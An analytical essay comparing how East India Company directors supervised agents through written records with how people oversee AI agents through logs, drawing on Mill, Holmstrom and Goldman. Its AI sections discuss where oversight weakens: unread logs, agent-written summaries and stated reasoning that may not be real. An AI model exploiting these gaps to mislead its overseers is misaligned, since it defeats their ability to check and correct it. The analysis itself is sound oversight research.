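# Overseers less skilled than the agents they supervise: from company directors to AI

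## How company directors supervised men they could not see

An overseer has to find out what an agent did and judge whether it was done well. The overseer is the person or body answerable for the agent's conduct and entitled to correct it. The agent is whoever acts on the overseer's behalf, whether a company servant abroad or an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools. An overseer who cannot watch the work has to rely largely on the record, meaning everything kept of what the agent did and why. The English East India Company relied on such records for generations. It began as a trading firm and came to rule a large part of India from an office in the City of London, months away by sea.

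John Stuart Mill, the philosopher, worked in that office from 1823 to 1858, and on 21 and 22 June 1852 he explained its methods to a committee of the House of Lords. The transcript is in Mill's *Writings on India* (1990). When the committee asked why the system worked, Mill put first the fact that "the whole Government of India is carried on in writing". Officers in India reported every order and act on paper, and all the original correspondence went to London. If an officer disagreed with the government above him, or members of a governing council disagreed among themselves, each side wrote down its reasons and both sets went to London. Mill doubted that any other government had "a system of recordation so complete".

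Martin Moir's *Mill on India* (1990) describes two authorities in London that read the letters from India. Twenty-four directors, elected by the larger shareholders, sat as the Court of Directors and corresponded with the governors and councils at Calcutta, Bombay and Madras. Parliament set up the other authority, the Board of Control, in 1784, and in practice its President ran it on behalf of the British government. The Board received copies of every letter from India and could alter any reply, called a despatch, before it left. "The man on the spot" was the period phrase for the official or trader in India who had to act before orders could reach him.

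Mill was defending his employer while Parliament reviewed the law under which the Company governed. Moir's introduction to Mill's volume describes Mill as in effect a senior Company spokesman. The directors were pleased with his performance and later raised his salary by £200, though Parliament still cut back the Company's independence in 1853. His description of the routine agrees well with other accounts, but his praise of it needs to be treated with more care. That praise can be partly checked against a case the Lords asked about.

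### One decision, from Sattara to London

The case was the removal of the Rajah of Sattara, a prince in western India whom the Company had put on the throne by a treaty of 1819. The treaty bound him to take the advice of the Resident, the Company's official at his court, and to have no dealings with foreign powers. Sir John Hobhouse gave the dates and many of the documents in a speech of July 1847, which is in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Hobhouse had been President of the Board of Control when London confirmed the removal, so he too was defending himself.

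In 1836 the Resident, General Lodwick, reported that Indian officers of an infantry regiment had accused the Rajah and his minister of trying to turn them against the British. A three-member commission that included Lodwick sat for twenty-four days that autumn, examined witnesses on oath and found the charge proved. The Bombay government then took up two further charges, that the Rajah had dealt secretly with the Portuguese at Goa and with the deposed ruler of Nagpore. In the early summer of 1838 the governor, Sir Robert Grant, and two members of his council each wrote a minute (a signed opinion with reasons), and all three held that the Rajah had plotted against the British.

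Their minutes went to the Governor-General, Lord Auckland. He had already written in April 1837 that the Rajah had at least countenanced the approach to the soldiers, though he thought the plot small and foolish. In September 1838 he accepted the other two charges, while admitting that the schemes looked "rather like the dream of delirium". Three members of his own council added their opinions. One of them, General Morison, advised against a trial because Indians would assume that any panel of British officers had met only to convict. Mill told the Lords that he believed the council members had written separately in this case but could not be certain, and the papers show that they had.

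A new governor of Bombay, Sir James Carnac, then offered to leave the Rajah on the throne if he would sign the old terms again. The Rajah refused, and Carnac deposed him on 5 September 1839. The Court of Directors approved the deposition on 1 April 1840, almost seven months later. Four directors recorded their dissent. Eleven signed a long minute supporting the decision, in which they argued that the matter was political and that the standards of a criminal court did not apply to it.

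The record was impressive. Hobhouse cited the printed papers by page, up to page 1,291. His opponent Joseph Hume, in Hansard for the previous day, used the same documents to argue the reverse, and he had good material. The directors had praised the Rajah's government for years, and in December 1835 they wrote to him that they were sending a sword as a mark of their esteem. Hume also found a quarrel over estates in the correspondence. By his account, the directors had sided with the Rajah against Bombay, and this quarrel was the real origin of Bombay's hostility. A politician in Westminster could use papers written in India a decade earlier to build a case against the people who wrote them.

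The papers contained only what the Company's officers had collected. Another critic in Hansard complained that the Rajah had heard two witnesses' statements read aloud in Hindustani, had never received a copy in Marathi, and had heard nothing of the other charges until 23 August 1839, two weeks before he lost his throne. Hobhouse replied that the commissioners had offered to bring the witnesses in to repeat their evidence and that the Rajah had declined. That is a fair answer on the first charge, but it doesn't address the other two, which came up after the commission had finished. Mill told the Lords that London had all the knowledge "that the local authorities can supply". He meant it as praise, but the phrase also describes the system's limit fairly exactly.

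### What the readers actually read

Sattara was an unusually large case in an enormous correspondence. William Thornton, a colleague of Mill's, recalled that the directors' despatches filled about ten huge volumes a year, each five or six inches thick, and that Mill wrote two of the ten. Moir quotes this in the introduction to Mill's volume and also gives a firmer figure, from Mill's own list, of 1,713 despatches over his career. The 88 he drafted in 1844 filled about 2,120 pages in a copyist's handwriting. According to Mill, the letters from India were even bulkier, because officials there wrote in a hurry and therefore at length.

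Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, estimates that the correspondence trebled between 1793 and 1812 and doubled again by 1830. By 1807 the London office was two years behind in answering it. Mill assured the Lords that the indexing was good enough for anyone to find anything. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that anyone had read the correspondence.

The directors worked from summaries. James Melvill, the Company's Secretary, described the routine to a parliamentary committee in 1852, in evidence that Moir reprints. Each letter from India arrived with a "collection", a bundle of the earlier correspondence and the local government's proceedings on the subject. The department concerned wrote an abstract of the letter and sent printed copies to the Chairman, the Deputy Chairman and the committee of directors responsible. If the matter was not routine, the official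 in charge asked the two Chairmen what line to take. He then drafted a reply and gave it to them with the collection. The draft went unofficially to the President of the Board of Control, who returned it with or without changes. It then lay on the committee's table for about a week and went to the full Court for about another week, before going to the Board again, this time officially. At least thirteen directors signed the final copy.

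When one of the Lords asked Mill how the Chairman could read all the papers himself, Mill agreed that in every case somebody gave the Chairman the substance, sometimes in a memorandum and sometimes in a letter ready to send, with or without the clerk's own opinion. On a great deal of ordinary business, the Chairman gave no instructions and the clerks saw no need to ask for any. Samuel Johnson, who ran the drafting office until 1817, told a committee of shareholders in 1813 that he wrote the political despatches with hardly any direction from above. Philips notes, however, that several Chairmen testified that they supervised the drafting personally. The amount of direction probably varied with the Chairman, as Mill also thought.

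Two features of this arrangement may have helped keep the summary honest. The clerk who wrote it worked for the readers in London and had no part in the conduct he was summarising. The collection behind it was also always available. A Chairman who took an interest could send for the clerk, question him on the facts and call for whatever papers he wanted, and Mill said that some did.

The directors read the record to judge whether an agent had acted well, without trying to redo every decision. Mill described this review as "a very rigid examination" of general principles and of how officials had applied them to particular cases, and he expressly excluded the details. A director reading about a land settlement would ask whether the policy was sound and whether the official had followed it sensibly, but would not recalculate each village's assessment.

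Mill said there were "very few acts of the Government of India" that London could set aside once done. He said the directors could stop corrupt dealing when they detected it, cancel improper appointments, control salaries and put right the grievances of individuals, but could only comment on large political measures. The Company's Chairmen had written much the same to the Board in 1829, in a letter that Philips quotes. They called the system "a Government of checks", conceded that every check caused delay, and said that instructions seldom reached India in time to be acted on. The deposition of the Rajah of Sattara fits this description. Hobhouse told the Commons that he had urged Carnac to treat the Rajah leniently and had been surprised and disappointed by the deposition, but he supported it anyway.

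A comment from London was valuable because it guided later decisions. An official in Calcutta who had read twenty years of despatches knew roughly what London would approve, and Mill claimed that the general principle behind almost every measure had already been discussed in the correspondence. He acknowledged, unprompted, that governments dislike committing themselves to principles, which weakened the system. He thought the directors of 1852 were perhaps worse in this respect than their predecessors because more of them read the papers. Until the 1830s, an overworked committee of nine senior directors had handled most of the Indian correspondence, and fairly cursorily. By 1852 all twenty-four directors took part, which led to more objections and made it harder to write a general statement that a majority would sign.

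### Why two bodies

Mill's second main argument was for what he called "double revision", review by both the Court and the Board. He thought the duplication made the review serious. Several of the Lords plainly saw only duplication, and a modern reader is likely to see it the same way.

Mill reasoned from the division of powers between the directors and the Board. On ordinary business the directors drafted each despatch, but they could not send it without the Board's consent. The Board could overrule them, but it could not normally begin a despatch unless they had failed to produce one. The directors could therefore only persuade, which gave them every motive to study the papers, to hire able people to draft for them, and to put their reasons as strongly as they could. The Board's President generally knew less about India than they did, and he would hesitate to overrule an informed body unless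 he could produce reasons at least as good. Mill also told the Lords that it mattered in practice that two sets of subordinates, employed by different masters, went through the same papers one after the other.

If Parliament merged the two into a single council under a minister, Mill argued, most of this would disappear. The minister would make both the first proposal and the final decision, and the councillors, knowing this, would stop doing the work. He pressed the point because he saw no effective outside check on the government of India. The British public knew little about India and cared even less. The people of India had no elected assembly, and Mill, in keeping with his employer's view, did not think them ready for one. Disagreement therefore had to come from people inside the government with different positions and prejudices, since "discussion, by persons all of one mind, is of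 no use".

The argument is a good one, and versions of it are common in audit design, but it is less clear how well it described the Company. Mill said that the Board changed the substance of a despatch less than once in a hundred times, and offered this as proof that the directors really governed. He then conceded that the Chairmen seldom sent up a draft they knew the President would reject. A low rate of correction can mean that the Chairmen reviewed drafts well or that they had learned what the President would accept, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. Moir's spot-checks of the surviving files suggest that the Board changed most of Mill's political drafts, often slightly, at the unofficial stage, before any formal disagreement could arise.

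The Board could send its own secret orders on war, peace and diplomacy through a committee of three directors, leaving out the other twenty-one. These were arguably the subjects on which a second opinion mattered most. Mill acknowledged that some important papers never reached the full Court.

The President of the Board of Control, who reviewed the directors' decisions, did not always wait for them before making up his mind. In February 1840, while the directors were still considering the Sattara papers, the shareholders held a special meeting on the case, which The Spectator reported. A Captain Cogan said that Hobhouse, the President, had told him in an interview that he would support the Government of India and would not let the Rajah return to the throne. If Cogan reported this correctly, Hobhouse had decided weeks before the directors gave their ruling. The shareholders, who could debate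 the case publicly but could not reverse any decision, voted 56 to 26 against a motion to put the documents before them.

The directors cared about who saw the record as well as what was in it. Records detailed enough to expose an agent's mistakes were also valuable to outsiders, and by 1785 the directors had long regretted that their servants in India were sending official papers, and sometimes selling them, to private correspondents in London. The order that followed, printed in Ahluwalia's *A Significant Order on Record Management*, restricted access to the members of each governing board, their secretaries and the people those secretaries trusted. If copies turned up in anyone else's hands, the directors would try to find out who had passed them on, and would dismiss any servant found guilty of disobeying.

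### AI agents and their logs

Much like the men the Company's directors supervised, an AI agent today acts for someone who is not watching. It is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text of its own. A chatbot uses such a model to answer questions, while an agent connects it to tools, such as a web browser, a company's files or a system for running code, so that it can carry out tasks.

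An AI agent works in a loop. A person gives it a task, such as finding out why a payroll program is overpaying some staff and fixing it. The model writes a first step, perhaps a command to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write the next step. It may open thirty files, change four of them, run the program's tests, and change one of the files again after two tests fail. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished, reaches a limit, or is stopped by somebody. Some agents pause for permission before a risky step, such as deleting data or sending a payment. Others run from start to finish without asking, and a large task may involve many agents working at once.

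The log, which is recorded automatically, normally contains the instructions the agent received, every action it took, what each tool returned, and the reasoning the model wrote between steps. This reasoning is much like a council member's minute, since both explain in ordinary language why the writer means to do something. The reasons a model gives may not be its real ones, and the same could be true of Sir Robert Grant's.

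An AI log is better in one respect than any record Mill had. Officials in India wrote the record of their own conduct, so one who wanted to hide a payment could leave it out of his letter. The software that runs an AI agent's commands records each one as it runs, so a properly built log will include a step even if the agent never mentions it.

The person who set the task often reads only the closing message, in which the agent reports what it has done, and perhaps looks over the finished work. Engineers may go back through the full log when something has visibly gone wrong. Companies that build or use agents may also have staff who read samples of the logs, and automatic monitors, many of them AI models themselves, that scan the rest for signs of trouble. Most pages of most logs are probably never read by a person. A Chairman of the East India Company also relied on summaries, but his were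 written by a clerk in his own office who had the whole collection on the desk, while the closing message is written by the agent whose work it describes.

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in the time a person needs to read about ten of them. Unless it stops to ask, its overseer learns of them afterwards, as the directors learned of Sattara. Some of the actions can be reversed, since software keeps old versions of files, but a payment or a published message is harder to take back.

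An overseer of AI agents can therefore have what Mill praised, a written record of every act and the reasons for it, within seconds instead of months. The directors who had the Sattara papers followed the charges, weighed the witnesses' testimony, and in four cases told a Governor-General that he was wrong. What did a director have to know, and how able did he have to be, to make use of such a record?

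## Were the directors really the equals of their agents?

The directors probably were the equals of their agents for the Company's first century and a half, because both were in the same trade. A young man joined the service in India as a "writer", or junior clerk, after showing that he could keep a merchant's accounts. He copied letters and ledgers for some years and then bought and sold goods on the Company's behalf. Parker (1977), in *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790*, followed the lives of all 138 men who sat on the Court in those years, and City merchants were by far the largest group. At least eleven of the twenty-four directors in 1754 had some connection with the cloth trade. A director with that background could read a ledger from Madras about as well as the clerk who had kept it, since it was in English and listed the kinds of purchase he made himself.

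Many of the agents were also relatives of the directors. Parker compares the Company's supercargoes, who managed its buying and selling in China, with the sons whom London merchants sent to Aleppo or Smyrna to learn the family business. Whichcott Turner, whose father and brothers sold cloth to the Company, became a supercargo in 1716. He spent some years at Canton, set up as a cloth merchant in London and then joined the Court. According to Philips, twelve of the Company's twenty men at Canton were still close relatives of directors in 1795.

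The directors could judge cloth without help. In 1754 they investigated a complaint that Brice Fisher, a London dealer who supplied English cloth for export, had sold the Company poor cloth. One director said that a colleague, Richard Chauncy, had passed the buyers a slip of paper the year before and told them to take five hundred pieces. Chauncy denied it, and the man who had taken the slip could not remember the words. The Court's vote on whether Fisher had been negligent was tied, so the motion lapsed. Fisher had friends on the Court, who could probably judge cloth as well as his accusers could.

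### Who sat on the Court

The Company's work then changed much faster than its directors did. Robert Clive, one of its officers, defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and put another in his place. In 1765 the Company took over collecting the province's land tax, which paid for its government. The directors, few of whom had ever lived in India, were now answerable for taxing many millions of people.

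By Parker's count, two of the twenty-four directors in 1754 had been civil servants of the Company in India. The number rose to seven in 1766 and had fallen to three by 1773. It never exceeded seven in the 1770s, even with independent merchants included. Of the seven in 1766, only three had served in Bengal, and one of those, William Barwell, had been governor there in the 1740s, when the Company was only a trader. The counts exclude supercargoes and ships' captains, who had also been to Asia but had not governed territory.

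Some of the agents complained about the directors' lack of experience in India. Clive wrote from India in 1758 that he expected more from the new Chairman, Laurence Sulivan, who had served at Bombay, than from men with "no experience but what they have picked up in the City of London". Harry Verelst, a senior official in Bengal, wrote in 1763 that the Company would do better with more of its old servants on the Court.

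Contested elections also deprived the Court of much of the experience it had. In 1754 twelve directors had served for ten years or more. By 1759 only one had, and ten of the twenty-four were in their first year. Faction leaders wanted votes and cared little who cast them. In 1773 the family of Richard Barwell, William's son and an ambitious official in Bengal, secured a seat for a friend, the writer John Hawkesworth, so an agent had in effect chosen one of his own overseers. Parker calls Hawkesworth "totally unsuitable", but concludes that the Company could function with a number of such men if it had an able Chairman, a core of directors who worked, and a competent office.

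More of the later directors had lived in India. Philips counts 110 directors between 1784 and 1834, well over half of whom had lived there. In 1794 twenty of the thirty directors (twenty-four in office and six sitting out a compulsory year) had done so, though by 1832 the number had fallen to fifteen. Mill told the Lords in 1852 that nearly all the directors chosen since the charter of 1833 had served in India. He said this was because London merchants and bankers had little to gain from a seat once the Company stopped trading.

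However, a director who had served in India did not necessarily have current or relevant knowledge. Until 1834 a new director waited about twelve years on average to join the senior committee that handled the Indian correspondence, and Philips remarks that by then his knowledge was probably out of date. Parker thinks that Sulivan's generation, who had learned their business in a small trading settlement surrounded by stronger powers, had little training for governing Bengal.

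Mill said that the difficulty of canvassing had kept some of the Company's most eminent servants from standing for election as directors. Sweny Toone, a retired officer of the Bengal army, canvassed from seven in the morning until midnight and wrote that "a campaign is nothing to a canvass". He won, but lost his health in the process.

### Agents who became overseers

Even so, some agents did become directors, which is the best evidence that the two groups were peers. Frederick Pigou resigned as a supercargo in July 1757, told the directors that he was ready to go on serving them at home, and joined the Court the next April. Thomas Saunders returned from governing Madras and became a director in 1757 with the help of John Payne, an influential City director. Until then, Payne had learned about India largely from his correspondents there. A director who had spent years writing reports home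 would know how another agent might word a failure.

Some men also moved from the directorship to posts in India. A fall in the Company's stock in 1769 ruined several directors' finances, and the elderly Sulivan and two others were ready to return to India to repair them. Parker found little sign that anyone thought such a move a step down. Directors with a purely City background also took Indian posts. In 1774 a group of shareholders demanded to know whether one candidate, William James, had given up all thought of becoming governor of Bombay.

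This made the Court better informed but less independent. Several directors who had served at Madras had lent money to the Nawab of Arcot, a local ruler, in a business where interest rates were extortionate. Josias Du Pré, a former director, went out as governor of Madras in 1769 partly to recover what another ruler owed to him and a friend. Du Pré could have understood any letter from Madras, but his own stake made him a poor judge of letters about princes' debts. In 1773 Parliament barred returning servants from the Court for two years, to allow time to look into their conduct. Parker thinks a well-connected man could get round the rule by obtaining a pardon from the directors.

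### The men who read for the directors

Mill told the Lords that the study of India had to be "as much a profession in itself as law or medicine", and that even the most cultivated Governor-General would have to serve an apprenticeship on arrival. He was arguing against rule by a minister, but his point also counts against the directors. The merchants among them had never served such an apprenticeship, and those who had served in India had done so long ago, often in a different province.

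Much of the professional reading therefore fell to the Examiner's Office, the drafting office where Mill worked. Until 1804, Samuel Johnson did nearly all of the office's drafting, covering politics, revenue, justice and the army, with five junior clerks under him. When the load grew too great, the Company gave some subjects to his senior clerks and the military letters to the Auditor, but the arrears kept growing.

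The Company had always filled vacancies in the office by seniority. According to Moir, the more perceptive directors gradually persuaded the rest that seniority could not be relied on to produce good enough men, and that it was better to disappoint the clerks than to have "momentous business imperfectly performed". In 1809 the directors hired two outsiders, which displeased the clerks they had passed over. Nathaniel Halhed, aged fifty-eight, had served in Bengal and was a noted scholar of its languages. William McCulloch, aged thirty-five, had caught the directors' attention with some newspaper articles on trade.

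In May 1819 a committee of the Court reported that the work needed men of great intellectual and literary ability, and that the existing staff could not supply them. It brought in three more outsiders. Edward Strachey was a retired Bengal judge. Thomas Love Peacock was a novelist, and the directors tested him by having him write a paper comparing two ways of taxing Indian land. James Mill, John Stuart's father, had just published a long history of British India. He had never been to India and knew none of its languages, but he argued in his preface that a qualified man could learn more about the country in a year in his study than in a lifetime there. The Company put him in charge of the revenue correspondence.

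From 1825 the Company declared the higher posts "open to talent" and ruled that long service alone gave no claim to them. By then it had also begun to train its own readers. The younger Mill joined at seventeen and drafted despatches from the start, at first with heavy correction from his superiors. After nearly five years the directors ended his apprenticeship and promoted him. He soon ran the correspondence about the Indian princely states, though he never saw India either.

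In disputes between the Court and the Board of Control, Philips usually finds the Court's arguments more convincing. These were mostly the Examiners' work, so this is some evidence of their skill. But the Board was also in London, and both offices could accept a well-argued despatch that was wrong about a village in Bihar.

### The Bengal revenue records

The land revenue of Bengal was the hardest test, because the Company's agents could not read the records properly. Cultivators paid rent to a zamindar, a landholder with a hereditary right to collect it, who kept a share and passed the rest to the government. What an estate could afford depended on its soil, its crops, the custom of the district, the extra charges that earlier officials had added, and the plots that had been exempted. Village accountants kept their papers in Bengali, hereditary registrars called kanungos kept the district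 records, and the higher accounts were in Persian. The bigha, the unit of area, varied from place to place.

A Company official could have every page translated and might still not know whether a figure meant money collected, money someone had once hoped to collect, or an old fiction that everyone local understood. The zamindars, accountants and kanungos did know, but they had good reasons not to explain. The official in Bengal was supposed to be the expert whom the directors supervised, but he was in much the same position towards his Indian record-keepers as a City merchant was towards him, and probably a worse one.

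At first the Company avoided the problem. Clive left the collecting to the Nawab's officers, and Verelst and his colleague Richard Becher, who both knew the revenue system well, wanted to keep it that way. Parker writes that the directors of 1769 overruled them and insisted on using the Company's own collectors. A famine followed in 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though modern historians have questioned his estimate. He also told them that the revenue collected in 1771 was higher than in 1768, because officials had kept it up by force. Anyone in London who looked only at the receipts for those years would have thought that Bengal was doing well.

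Officials could not work out what land was worth, so Hastings hoped to learn it from an auction. In 1772 the government began to let the right to collect revenue for five years to the highest bidders. Many bidders knew little more than the officials did, or just hoped for the best. They promised more than the land could yield and fell into arrears. In 1776 Hastings set up a commission to gather the detailed accounts from the districts, which took about two years.

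The Company also tried to train its own staff. It employed Persian translators, and Hastings encouraged young officials to study the languages. In 1778 Halhed, the scholar whom the London office hired thirty years later, published a Bengali grammar for the Company's servants. George Hadley, a director's son who had served in India, taught oriental languages in London and wrote introductory books on Persian and Hindi. In 1800 the government founded a college at Calcutta to teach new arrivals.

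Knowing the languages helped, but it did not settle what the accounts meant. John Shore, who had spent most of his career in revenue work, wrote in 1782 that the Company's revenue committee, however able and diligent, was bound to become a tool of its dewan, its chief Indian officer. A few years later he had a long dispute with James Grant, whom the Company had put in charge of the Indian revenue records. Grant studied the accounts of earlier governments and concluded that the zamindars were concealing an enormous sum. Shore thought Grant had mistaken the amounts demanded on paper for the amounts actually paid. Both men were intelligent and had years of experience, but they drew opposite conclusions about how much tax Bengal owed.

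Lord Cornwallis, the Governor-General, ended the search in 1793 with the Permanent Settlement, which fixed for ever the sum that each zamindar owed. A zamindar who paid kept whatever else he could make from the estate, and if he fell behind, the government could sell his land. Officials now needed to know only how much was due, when, and whether it had been paid, rather than what the fields produced. The Company no longer needed the kanungos' valuations, so it abolished their posts.

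Shore had wanted to test the figures for ten years first, because the government still knew too little, especially about what cultivators paid to zamindars. Cornwallis answered with a list of everything the Company had tried since 1769, from the first district supervisors to its collectors' latest reports. He saw no reason to think another ten years would produce the knowledge Shore was waiting for, since twenty years of inquiry had not.

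Historians only partly support the view that the Company fixed the demand because it could not read the accounts. Ranajit Guha, in *A Rule of Property for Bengal* (1963), traced the plan mainly to European ideas about property and agriculture, above all the belief that secure owners would improve their land. Philip Francis, a member of the council in Calcutta, had proposed a permanent demand in 1776. Parker records that Becher, by then a director, was ready to put the plan to the Court although he was not a political friend of Francis. In 1786 the directors told Cornwallis to rely on what districts had paid in the past and to avoid another round of detailed local inquiries.

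Jon Wilson's *The Domination of Strangers* (2008) gives ignorance a larger role. It argues that British officials felt like strangers in a society they could not interpret, and turned to fixed general rules because these did not depend on knowing anyone. Cornwallis's reply to Shore fits this account very well. But the idea of a permanent demand had other origins, and many people wanted it for other reasons, including a steady income for the Company and fewer chances for its collectors to take bribes. The failure to understand the accounts best explains why Cornwallis would not wait.

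Europeans could learn to understand the accounts. In the 1790s Alexander Read, Thomas Munro and other officers from Madras spent years in one group of districts, learned the local languages, had the land surveyed field by field and set a tax for individual cultivators. They relied heavily on Indian accountants and often set the tax too high, but they could argue with them about a particular field. Munro's method was one of the two that Peacock had to compare for the directors in 1819.

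The directors were their agents' peers in the sense that they could have learned what the agents knew. Few directors after 1765 already knew it, and hardly any Company official already knew what a Bengal kanungo knew. Given some years, a teacher and a reason to make the effort, a director could have learned to read what his agent read, as the younger Mill did in about five years at a desk in London. A Company official could have learned the kanungo's business too, though he would have needed longer and an honest teacher. The kanungo was ahead because he had grown up with the accounts, and another person could make up that lead within a career.

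## Lacking information and lacking competence

The directors of the East India Company could fail to judge an agent for three reasons. On Sattara, they had only the papers that the Company's officers had collected, and even a skilled reader could not have recovered what those officers left out. This was an information gap, in which the overseer has the skill to judge an act but lacks the facts. Bengal's revenue records produced a competence gap, in which the overseer has the facts but lacks the skill to judge what they show. By 1807 the London office had fallen two years behind on letters that its clerks had the skill to read. This was a volume gap, in which the overseer can understand any part of the record but does not have time to read it all.

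Each gap has its own remedy. Overseers who lack facts can demand fuller reports, install an automatic log, send someone to look, or ask a third party. None of this helps overseers who have the facts but cannot judge them. They have to learn the subject, hire someone who knows it, or change the arrangement so that it requires less skill, as Cornwallis did when he permanently fixed what each zamindar owed. Overseers who are short of time need more readers, good summaries, or a sensible way of choosing which parts to read.

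The wrong remedy can make things worse. The Company's demand for full written reports, for example, kept the directors in London well informed but also overwhelmed them with paperwork. Overseers can also find it hard to tell whether they lack information or competence. Someone who does not understand a subject may not know which facts to ask for, and may therefore feel well informed.

### What an extra signal is worth

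Economists have mostly studied overseers who lack information. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Bengt Holmstrom (1979) asked when an overseer gains from seeing more than the final result of an agent's work. In one of his examples, a machine's owner sees how long it runs before it breaks down, but not how much effort the repairman made. Luck also affects the running time.

If the owner could see the repairman's effort, he could pay a steady wage and penalise slacking. Since he can't, he has to tie the pay to the machine's running time, so the repairman loses pay when he has bad luck. This leaves both of them worse off. In Holmstrom's numerical version, the machine runs on average half as long as it would if the owner could watch.

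Now suppose the machine has a second component that the repairman cannot affect, and that the owner can find out after each breakdown which component failed. This information is a signal, y. The owner can pay the repairman more when the failure was outside the repairman's control, and so get the same effort for less money.

Holmstrom proved that "a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative". By valuable he meant that a contract using the signal could leave both sides better off. A signal is uninformative when the probability of seeing x and y together, given the effort a, splits into two factors:

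f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

The effort appears only in the second factor, which does not contain y, so an owner who already knows how long the machine ran would learn nothing more about the effort from y. In every other case the signal has some value, however noisy it is, and Holmstrom concluded that even "the most casual supervision" could benefit both sides.

He added that this holds if the signal costs nothing to collect and use, and that the proof does not show how large the benefit is. The overseer must also be able to act on the signal. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) showed that an informative signal can be worthless when limits on pay prevent the overseer from adjusting it. The directors had a similar difficulty because they could rarely reverse what an official in India had already done.

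The result also assumes that an owner who sees the signal knows what it means. In Holmstrom's model, the signal y is "observed by both parties", and both agree on how likely each reading is at each level of effort. Later in the paper, he lets the agent learn something about the job before choosing how hard to work, but the owner still knows how to interpret y. A real owner might look at the broken part and not know which component it came from, even though a mechanic would know at once.

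The theory can describe that owner. Holmstrom thought that signals could be compared in general only by their fineness, an idea he took from the mathematician David Blackwell's 1951 work. One signal is coarser than another if someone could produce it from the other by lumping some readings together or blurring them at random. Whatever the decision, someone with the finer signal can do at least as well as someone with the coarser one. According to *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014), later economists proved the same for contracts, where an overseer with the finer signal loses less from being unable to watch the agent.

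Suppose an agent's log might show any of four courses of action, A, B, C and D, of which A and B are sound and C and D are not. An expert can tell all four apart. A less skilled reader recognises A and D but cannot tell B from C, and so learns less from the same log. A longer log will not help unless it marks the difference between B and C in a way this reader can recognise.

An economics textbook chapter, *Moral Hazard*, defines the overseer as the player with "the coarser information partition", meaning the one who cannot tell apart some situations that the agent can. This definition does not distinguish overseers who lack facts from overseers who lack skill. The mathematics works without that distinction, but anyone who wants to fix the problem needs it, because more facts will help only overseers who lack facts.

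Holmstrom's proof shows that whenever a detailed signal has value, a suitable yes-or-no version of it usually has some value too. An overseer who reads records poorly, and can only sort them into two groups, can therefore still benefit as long as the groups are related to how the agent behaved.

### The same record with different readers

The value of a complete record depends on how well the overseer can judge what it contains. Suppose that half of an agent's acts are sound and that the overseer reads a complete record of each act before approving or rejecting it. Approving a sound act gains 1, approving an unsound act loses 1, and rejecting an act gives 0. Out of a hundred acts, an overseer who always judges correctly approves the fifty sound ones and gains 50, or 0.5 per act. An overseer who is right 70% of the time approves thirty-five sound acts and fifteen unsound ones, for a net gain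 of 20, or 0.2 per act. An overseer who guesses approves twenty-five of each and gains nothing, even with a complete record.

More generally, a reader who is right with probability p gains p − 0.5 per act. The table also includes two common problems. In the first, the record is missing for a fifth of the acts, and the overseer can gain no more than 0 on those. In the second, the record is complete, but the overseer has time to read only a tenth of it.

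| Reader | Complete record, all of it read | Record missing for a fifth of the acts | Complete record, a tenth of it read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filling in the missing fifth of the logs is worth 0.10 per act to a perfect reader, 0.04 to one who is right 70% of the time, and nothing to one who guesses. Better logs therefore help skilled readers most. But skill does not make up for a severe lack of time. A perfect reader who reads a tenth of the acts gains much less than a mediocre reader who reads them all, and would have to read two-fifths of them to match the mediocre reader's gain.

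These figures overstate how useful a mediocre reader is, because they assume that mistakes do little harm and that half of the acts are bad. If approving an unsound act loses 10 instead of 1, a reader who is right 70% of the time loses 1.15 per act on average and would do better to reject everything. Reading the record is worthwhile only for someone who is right more than about 91% of the time.

An overseer also has to be more accurate to be useful when the agent is more reliable. Suppose that 95% of the acts are sound and a mistake again loses 1. An overseer who approves everything unread gains 0.90 per act, while the reader who is right 70% of the time gains only 0.65, because he turns down so many good acts. A reader has to be right more than 95% of the time to gain more than one who approves everything. People who know when they are unsure can do better by overruling the agent only when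 they are confident. But an overseer who was useful when the agent was mediocre can become useless just because the agent has improved.

### Judging someone who knows more

The problem of judging an expert is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) posed a modern version, in which two experts disagree and a novice has to decide which of them to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject that he trusts, and he lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before he has to choose. An overseer in the novice's position therefore cannot close the competence gap by learning.

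Goldman compares the novice with a juror who hears two witnesses to a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Experts are harder to check in this way, because much of what they rely on is reasoning.

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric and esoteric ones. A novice may be able to check exoteric statements, either at the time or later. Esoteric statements belong to the expert's field, and a novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether they are true, either because he does not understand the words or because he understands them but still cannot assess the claim. Even when he accepts the evidence, he also has trouble judging how strongly it supports the conclusion.

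An AI agent writes its reasoning in ordinary language, so the greater danger in its log is statements that a reader understands but cannot assess. Suppose an agent fixing a payroll program reports that it has changed how the program rounds part-days of leave, and that everyone now receives the right pay. A payroll manager can check the claim about pay against the contracts. She can also understand the rounding change, but she may have no idea whether it will cause an error at the end of the tax year.

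Goldman thinks a novice has other evidence to go on. The novice can compare how the two experts argue, see how many other experts agree with each, and consult people or institutions that rate experts, such as those that award degrees. He can also look for interests that might bias the two experts, and examine their track records.

All of this evidence has problems. A novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, but he warns that a quick, smooth manner can simply come from good coaching. The number of experts on each side can also mislead. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

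An overseer is usually worse placed than Goldman's novice, who can compare two experts. The Company's directors could compare the views in council members' separate minutes, but a single AI agent's log contains only that agent's account. The agent's track record is useful to the extent that people could check its earlier results. Two years of correct payrolls are good evidence about next month's payroll, but much weaker evidence about a task whose outcome nobody can verify.

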